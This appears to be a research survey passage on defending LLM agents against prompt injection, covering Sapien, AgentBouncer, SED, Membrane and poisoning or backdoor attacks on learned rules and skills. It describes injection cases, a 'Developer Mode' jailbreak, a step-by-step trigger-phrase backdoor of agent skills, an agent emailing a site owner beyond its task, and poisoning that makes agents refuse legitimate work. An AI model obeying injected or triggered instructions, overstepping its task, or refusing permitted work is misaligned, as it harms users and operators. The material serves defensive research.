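One way to keep injected text out of a policy is to write the policy before the agent reads any. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this separately for every task. Before the agent starts work, a language model writes rules using only the user's request and the documentation of the available tools. Sapien then checks each of the agent's tool calls against those rules.

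For the request "summarize my new mail", a suitable policy lets the assistant list mail, read any number of messages and send one mail to the user. If an injected message leads the assistant to request the customer list file, Sapien blocks the call. The message can't change the policy, because it is never given to the model that writes the policy. The policy expires when the task ends, so one bad run can't create permissions for the next.

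The rules can also refer to data the agent retrieves during a task. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a request to refund "the person who sent me money last week". The agent must first list the transactions, and it may then send money only if the recipient appears in that list as a sender and the amount appears there too. The list is untrusted data, but it only supplies values for a check that the policy already contains. For the mail assistant, a similar rule could allow replies only to people who had written to the user.

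Tiffany and colleagues evaluated Sapien on AgentDojo, a set of short agent tasks, and Toolathlon, a set of longer ones. They assumed an attacker already had full control of the agent and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they tested a simple list of permitted tools, also written from the user's request.

| Tasks | Attacks per model | Blocked by the tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
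|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

The tool list does badly on Toolathlon because those attacks use tools that the task needs. Sapien does better because it also restricts the inputs and order of tool calls. On each set, more than 80% of the attacks it let through depended on the meaning of the content, such as false statements in a file the agent was supposed to write. The injected mail could also still make the assistant send its user a misleading summary.

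Sapien makes an exception when the user delegates the task to a document. If the request is "do the tasks on my TODO list", Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent fetches the list, using rules written from the list's contents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that these rules still reflect what the user wants, because the user chose to take instructions from that document. Someone who can edit the document can therefore obtain permissions, but only for that task. Vague requests such as "handle my inbox" are also a problem, because Sapien writes broad policies for them.

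Writing rules without looking at the data causes errors that learning would avoid. In one task, the request mentioned the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury", so a rule requiring the longer name would block a legitimate booking. Learning from earlier runs would probably have included the shorter name in the policy. Such errors were uncommon, and across the four models Sapien completed 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent with no policy. Sapien also made tasks slower. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on Toolathlon, writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per task, and the average task time rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

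Task-specific rules also limit an agent's own misbehavior. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" message during a search, looked up the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited mail. A policy for a search would not normally allow the agent to send mail.

### A small fixed profile and a judge

Sapien assumes that tools do what their documentation describes. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) considers coding agents whose tools may be malicious. In its example, a tool that checks a patch also deletes a system file of password hashes, though the tool call looks harmless. AgentBouncer therefore controls the system calls that a tool makes, as Systrace does for ordinary programs.

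AgentBouncer starts with a fixed profile of 60 allow rules for things most programs need, such as running programs in /bin and reading shared libraries. Joos and Pradel based the profile on the usual layout of a Unix system, their assumptions about which software is trustworthy, and system calls they observed while running a coding agent. An injected action during those observations could in principle have influenced the profile, but a person can read 60 rules in a few minutes, and a rule allowing access to someone's credentials would stand out.

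A language model judges requests that the profile doesn't cover. It uses the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation to decide whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary a request seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. In a typical task without an attack, the profile settled 97% of some 28,000 requests, and the model judged about 8.

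Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks that delivered malicious instructions or code to the agent through the task description, a tool, a planted script or the repository it was working on. The attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time without a defense and 10.6% of the time with AgentBouncer. The agent solved about as many programming tasks as before (73% against 71%).

Joos and Pradel also tested the profile without the judge, refusing everything it didn't cover. This stopped all 340 attacks, but the agent solved only 8% of its tasks and never managed to write its changes to the source code. A fixed profile would need many more permissions to be useful by itself. If they learned those permissions from further runs, they would face the same contamination problem as AgentGuardian, and the profile would become harder to read.

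AgentBouncer withholds tool output from the judge, but injected text can still influence the judge through the task description or the agent's explanation. Attacks that placed instructions in the task description succeeded in 14% of cases, twice the rate of the other attacks. Sapien would also be vulnerable to these attacks, because its policy generator treats the user's request as trusted. Programmers who build requests automatically from issue reports and their comments therefore risk passing a stranger's instructions to either system.

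AgentBouncer also learns during each run, because it saves and reuses the judge's decisions. The judge may extend a permission to a whole folder, and this caused 2 of the 36 successful attacks. In one, a harmless command needed to read a file about the computer's processors, and the judge allowed reading everything under `/sys`. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without a new decision. AgentBouncer discards saved decisions when the run ends, so the tool could not have used that permission in the next task.

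## Agent defenses that learn rules from past attacks

Unlike AgentBouncer and Sapien, AgentGuardian keeps what it learns, as rules that list what an agent may do. Other defenses keep rules about what an agent must not do. After an attack succeeds, they examine the run and write a rule against the attack. These defenses need attacks in the record, because they have nothing to learn without them. An attacker can still influence the rules, but the damage is different.

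### How SED turns a harmful run into a rule

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, describe SED, which leaves the agent's language model unchanged and adds rules to its instructions. Each task goes through the same cycle:

1. SED compares the user's request with its stored rules and adds the three best matches to the agent's instructions, along with any more general rules that cover them.
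2. The agent carries out the task.
3. A language model acting as judge reads the whole trace and labels the run harmful or not. For a harmful run, it also describes what went wrong and quotes the evidence.
4. SED stores nothing from a harmless run. From a harmful one, another model call writes up to three rules, each with a scope, a list of warning signs and a list of responses.
5. SED compares each new rule with the existing ones. It then adds the rule, merges it with a similar one or files it under a more general rule.

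One published rule covers requests for the model to enter an unrestricted "Developer Mode." Under the rule, the agent should refuse the role but still do any harmless task in the request.

Like Systrace, SED can create a rule from one observation. Systrace enforces its rules from outside the program, while SED's rules are text that the agent's own model has to interpret. In one of the eight test suites, a separate guard could also block tool calls. SED can learn from an attack only after that attack has succeeded once.

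SED works well against the attacks it was built for. On AgentDojo, injected instructions achieved the attacker's goal in 49% of cases when the agent had no defense. SED reduced this to 0.42%, and the best competing defense reduced it to 3.7%. The agent completed as many ordinary tasks with SED as without it.

Le and colleagues also found that SED's rules can make an agent refuse harmless tasks. They tested 14 rules that SED had learned from 11 harmful runs on AgentHarm, a set of tasks that tests whether agents assist with misuse. On harmless tasks from the same set, the rules raised over-refusal from 0% to 5.1%. Scores on these tasks fell a little further when SED kept learning during them. Some of the tasks reach a legitimate goal through steps that look harmful, such as paying an investigator through a site on an anonymity network. The judge labeled such runs harmful, and the resulting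 rules blocked similar harmless runs.

### One injected instruction and a rule that is too broad

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) asked whether an attacker could cause this over-refusal on purpose. In AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, they hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent, running on the Nemotron model, obeyed, and SED's judge correctly labeled the run harmful.

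SED should have learned that an agent must not follow instructions in messages to change a channel's membership, but it could write a rule that treated every membership change as unsafe, whoever asked for it.

Noor and Jiang measured the damage by freezing SED's memory after this one run and giving the agent five legitimate membership and invitation tasks and four unrelated ones. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. For comparison, they used a copy of SED that had learned from an ordinary injection but not from this one.

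The agent with the comparison copy completed all 50 legitimate membership tasks. With the poisoned copy it completed 18, with at least one failure in each of the ten repetitions, though it still completed every unrelated task. The injection failed in all 60 attempts, whereas it had succeeded in all six places where Noor and Jiang planted it when the agent had no defense. An administrator who tested only whether SED still stopped the attack would have missed the failures on legitimate tasks.

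The size of the effect is uncertain. The success rate was 36% in the first batch of ten repetitions, 52% in a second batch of ten, and 27% in a pilot of three. However, every repetition in both batches of ten had a lower success rate than the clean result.

The attacker also needs only one message; additional poisoned runs did not broaden the rule. During later harmless use, the success rate recovered only to about 60% to 65%, and requests to add several people at once remained affected. Noor and Jiang never saw SED delete the rule.

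The attack requires an agent that follows the injected instruction, because otherwise SED has no harmful run to learn from. Noor and Jiang tried eight Slack injections and eight banking injections on each of several models. Nemotron followed 15 of the 16 and gpt-oss-120b followed 13, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 followed none. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also resisted, though in a somewhat different test.

This limit is probably less reassuring than it looks. When Le and colleagues tested Kimi K3 without a defense in three other simulated workplaces, planted instructions succeeded in 26% to 41% of cases. A model that resists 16 injections may still follow a later one, and an attacker who can send many messages needs only one to work.

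Noor and Jiang also changed how SED decides what to learn from. They report that SED's released code for AgentDojo uses the benchmark's answer key for this decision, which a deployed system would not have, so they used SED's judge instead. Le and colleagues describe a judge that never sees the benchmark's labels, so it is unclear whether the 0.42% figure came from using the judge or the answer key.

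### Direct attacks that failed, and rules nobody attacked

Noor and Jiang tried to corrupt SED in five more direct ways, and none worked:

- They tried to get an injected instruction copied into a stored rule. The model that writes the rules described the attack in general terms and left the instruction out.
- They filled the memory with other entries to crowd out a useful rule. SED selects rules by relevance, so the useful one still ranked high.
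- They added related rules, hoping that SED would combine them into an unsafe general one. SED kept the protection or strengthened it.
- They planted false reports of harm in tool results, such as fake audit logs and receipts. The judge looked at what the agent had done and was not fooled in any of ten cases.
- They divided a harmful outcome into steps that each looked harmless. The judge recognized the harm in all three cases.

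The samples, of ten and three cases, are small, and the same model served as judge and rule writer throughout. Still, the results suggest that misleading SED's judge is harder than giving it a real attack from which SED generalizes too broadly.

SED can also write bad rules when nobody attacks it. In harmless test scenarios, the judge sometimes labeled a run harmful because the agent had added an internal colleague, summarized a restricted channel for someone with access to it, or made a legitimate change to a record. SED then turned those runs into restrictive rules, as happened with the investigator's payment in the tests by Le and colleagues. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens. For an agent that resists injections, these mistakes may matter more than the attack, since they can occur without a successful injection.

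### Two ways to narrow the rules

Noor and Jiang tested two repairs that act before SED stores a rule. The first gives the rule writer a matched harmless example alongside the harmful run, to show what should remain allowed. A person has to choose the example.

The second repair is an automatic test of a rule's breadth:

1. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the same kind as the blocked action. For the Slack attack, these include adding one person, adding several, and inviting insiders and outsiders.
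2. The test marks a rule as too broad if it restricts such actions without considering who asked for them. It also asks a model whether the rule would reject the eight requests.
3. A rule that is too broad goes back to the rule writer, which must exempt the user's own requests but keep blocking the original attack. It gets at most two attempts.
4. If neither attempt is satisfactory, SED keeps the narrowest version that still detects the attack, and the test logs the case.

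SED proposed 25 rules in the ten Nemotron repetitions, and 15 were already narrow enough. The test successfully narrowed nine others and left one too broad.

The table shows the share of legitimate membership tasks each agent completed. The Nemotron figures come from the second batch, where the poisoned result was 52%. For gpt-oss-120b, Noor and Jiang counted only the tasks it could reliably complete before the poisoning.

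| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Before the poisoning | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| Poisoned, matched example | 82% | 72% |
| Poisoned, breadth test | 88% | 60% |

The injection failed in all 60 attempts under every condition, so neither repair weakened the defense against it. The results do not show which repair is better, because the ranking differs between the agents and the gap on Nemotron is within the margin of error.

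On one task, adding several people at once, Nemotron completed 8 of 10 repetitions with the breadth test and 3 of 10 with the matched example. This is unsurprising, since the test's requests include such cases and a single example covers only one situation. The model that wrote the eight requests never saw the evaluation tasks, but the request categories match those tasks closely. Whether the test would work as well for payments or file deletions is unknown.

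Neither repair fully stopped Nemotron from failing legitimate tasks. With the breadth test, it failed at least one in five of the ten repetitions, and with the matched example it did so in seven. In some cases the rule contained the correct exemption, but the agent refused anyway because the request resembled the attack. An AppArmor rule can't fail this way, since the kernel applies it literally. With SED, the agent could still refuse too much even if a person had reviewed and approved every stored rule.

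### Membrane's paired entries

The matched example comes from *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which builds the idea into the defense's memory. Membrane uses a separate guard model to decide whether a request may reach the protected model or agent. Each memory entry describes a type of attack and contains two sets of conditions, one for blocking a request and one for permitting a harmless request that looks similar.

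Choi and colleagues poisoned Membrane themselves. They first let it learn from 80 requests in HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful content, and 80 harmless counterparts. They then added poisoned material, at rates of 10% and 20%, that marked harmless requests as harmful in one set of tests and harmful requests as harmless in the other. The table shows the results at 20%.

| How the poison entered | Harmless requests refused, when the poison marked harmless requests as harmful | Attacks that succeeded, when the poison marked harmful requests as harmless |
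|---|---|---|
| No poison | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Through the normal learning process | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Written directly into the memory | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Written directly, but with a tenth of the usual weight | 10.8% | 2.1% |

Poison that went through the learning process had little effect because Membrane rarely retrieved it. It appeared in 2.3% to 7.5% of searches, and a filtering step removed more than a third of the poison that appeared. The guard also treats entries as background information and makes its own decision.

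An attacker who could write directly into the memory tripled the number of refusals but did not get more attacks through. Giving less weight to unvetted entries removed the increase in refusals. Like the firewalls that require more evidence from untrusted addresses, this defense depends on knowing where each entry came from.

Even without poisoning, continued learning from attacks raised Membrane's refusal rate for harmless requests in 11 of 12 tests with a type of attack it had not seen before. The largest change came with attacks that use persuasion against an agent. Their success rate fell from 74% to 35%, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5% to 17%, a trade an operator might well accept.

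Attackers have more reason to target the half of each entry that permits requests. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows both the guard's instructions and its memory and writes permitting conditions to exploit them, so the flat 2.1% does not rule out that attack.

### When agents learn skills

Some agents also learn to do tasks better by turning records of earlier runs into skills, which are written procedures that they load for similar tasks. Agents follow these procedures, so an attacker who can influence a skill may be able to add actions of their own.

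Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, did this with nothing but ordinary requests. Suppose the attacker wants an agent that edits invoices to replace the payment account whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The attack has three parts:

1. The attacker's requests include examples of correct and incorrect behavior. With the phrase present, the examples mark the extra action as correct, and without it they mark the extra action as wrong.
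2. The requests ask the agent to state the rule that the examples imply before applying it, so that the rule appears in the trace.
3. The attacker repeats this across different tasks, mixed with normal ones, so that the rule looks worth keeping.

In the experiments, the hidden action was harmless, such as writing a code into a particular spreadsheet cell. With GPT-5.5, the agent both completed the task and took the hidden action in about 70% of the requests that contained the trigger. When it completed one of these tasks, it almost always took the hidden action too.

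When only 5 of the 40 runs in the learning batch came from the attacker, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with the default model. Five later rounds of harmless learning did not steadily weaken the attack. On average, the attack worked almost as well as writing the rule into the skill by hand. The attacker's requests look odd to anyone who reads them, but the skill-learning system does not require a person to read them.

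The other two attacks on learned experience mostly make agents worse at their work. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used only runs in which the agent had solved its task correctly. They chose runs from several kinds of task where a particular shortcut happened to be right, and attached notes crediting the shortcut with the success. The system then wrote a skill that applied the shortcut everywhere. In the most extreme case, accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing fell from 79% to 4%. Performance at writing data-analysis code fell less, from 54% to 36%. The attacker in this test could choose which runs the system learned from, which an ordinary user usually can't.

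In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents unusual problems with correct solutions and warned that disaster would follow if the agents did not use those methods. The agents turned these cases into general rules. With GPT-4o, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 91% to 40%. In tasks that use tools, the average number of steps rose from 1.2 to 2.9, which wastes the operator's money. Without the warning, the attack on mathematics succeeded in 15% of cases instead of 59%.

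The OEP result is closer to SED's over-refusal than to a hidden payment rule, because the agent becomes too cautious but doesn't perform an action the attacker chose. The OEP attack also took more effort, because it had little effect when attack cases were only a small part of the batch the agent learned from. A single harmful run was enough against SED, which writes rules from each harmful run separately. SED could wait for several similar attacks before writing a rule, but those attacks would all have to succeed first.

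### Learned prohibitions and learned permissions

These results fit a difference between the two kinds of rule. A system that learns permissions allows only the actions on its list, while a system that learns prohibitions allows any action not on its list. If poisoning can only add entries, it can only make the first system allow more actions, which weakens security, and the second block more actions, which makes it less useful.

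Two companies could learn different rules from the mail assistant that obeyed a hidden instruction to send out the customer list. One learns permissions from that run and merges the injected calls with ordinary ones. The other uses the run to write a prohibition, which can be narrow or broad. The narrow version forbids sending files to an address that appears only in a message the assistant has read. The broad version forbids sending files outside the company. The table assumes that the assistant follows its rules.

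| Later request | Permissions, merged | Narrow prohibition | Broad prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new injected mail asks for the customer list | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
| The user asks to send a report to a colleague | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The user gives an outside accountant's address and asks to send a report there | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| The user asks to send an invoice to an accountant named in a customer's message | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |

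The last row shows that even a sensible prohibition can block legitimate work. Users will probably complain about that, but the other company gets no sign that the customer list went out.

An unnoticed attack does less harm when a defense learns prohibitions, as SED does, than when it learns permissions, as AgentGuardian does. If SED's judge misses an attack, SED learns nothing and the agent is as vulnerable as before, whereas AgentGuardian learns to permit the attack. But prohibitions also offer less protection to begin with, because a clean set of permissions blocks attacks that nobody has seen before, while Le and colleagues acknowledge that SED may do less well against attacks unlike those it has learned from.

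The difference holds only as long as poisoning can't remove or weaken a prohibition. SED merges and rewrites its rules and selects only a few for each task, so in principle an attacker could get one changed or crowded out. Noor and Jiang tried both without success. An attacker could also exploit exemptions, because they are learned permissions. Both repairs for SED add exemptions, and so does the permitting half of each Membrane entry. The breadth test writes its eight requests from the proposed rule and the attack, so the attacker's text might influence what the rule exempts. The test checks that the rewritten rule still detects the original attack, but a variant of the attack might get past the rule.

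Refusing legitimate requests can also weaken security. In the Slack experiment, the outsider was already in the private channel when SED wrote its rule. If that rule covers every membership change, the agent might refuse when an administrator asks it to remove the outsider. Noor and Jiang tested only requests to add or invite people, not to remove them. An operator may also switch the defense off if the agent refuses half of all legitimate requests, and the original injection would then work again.
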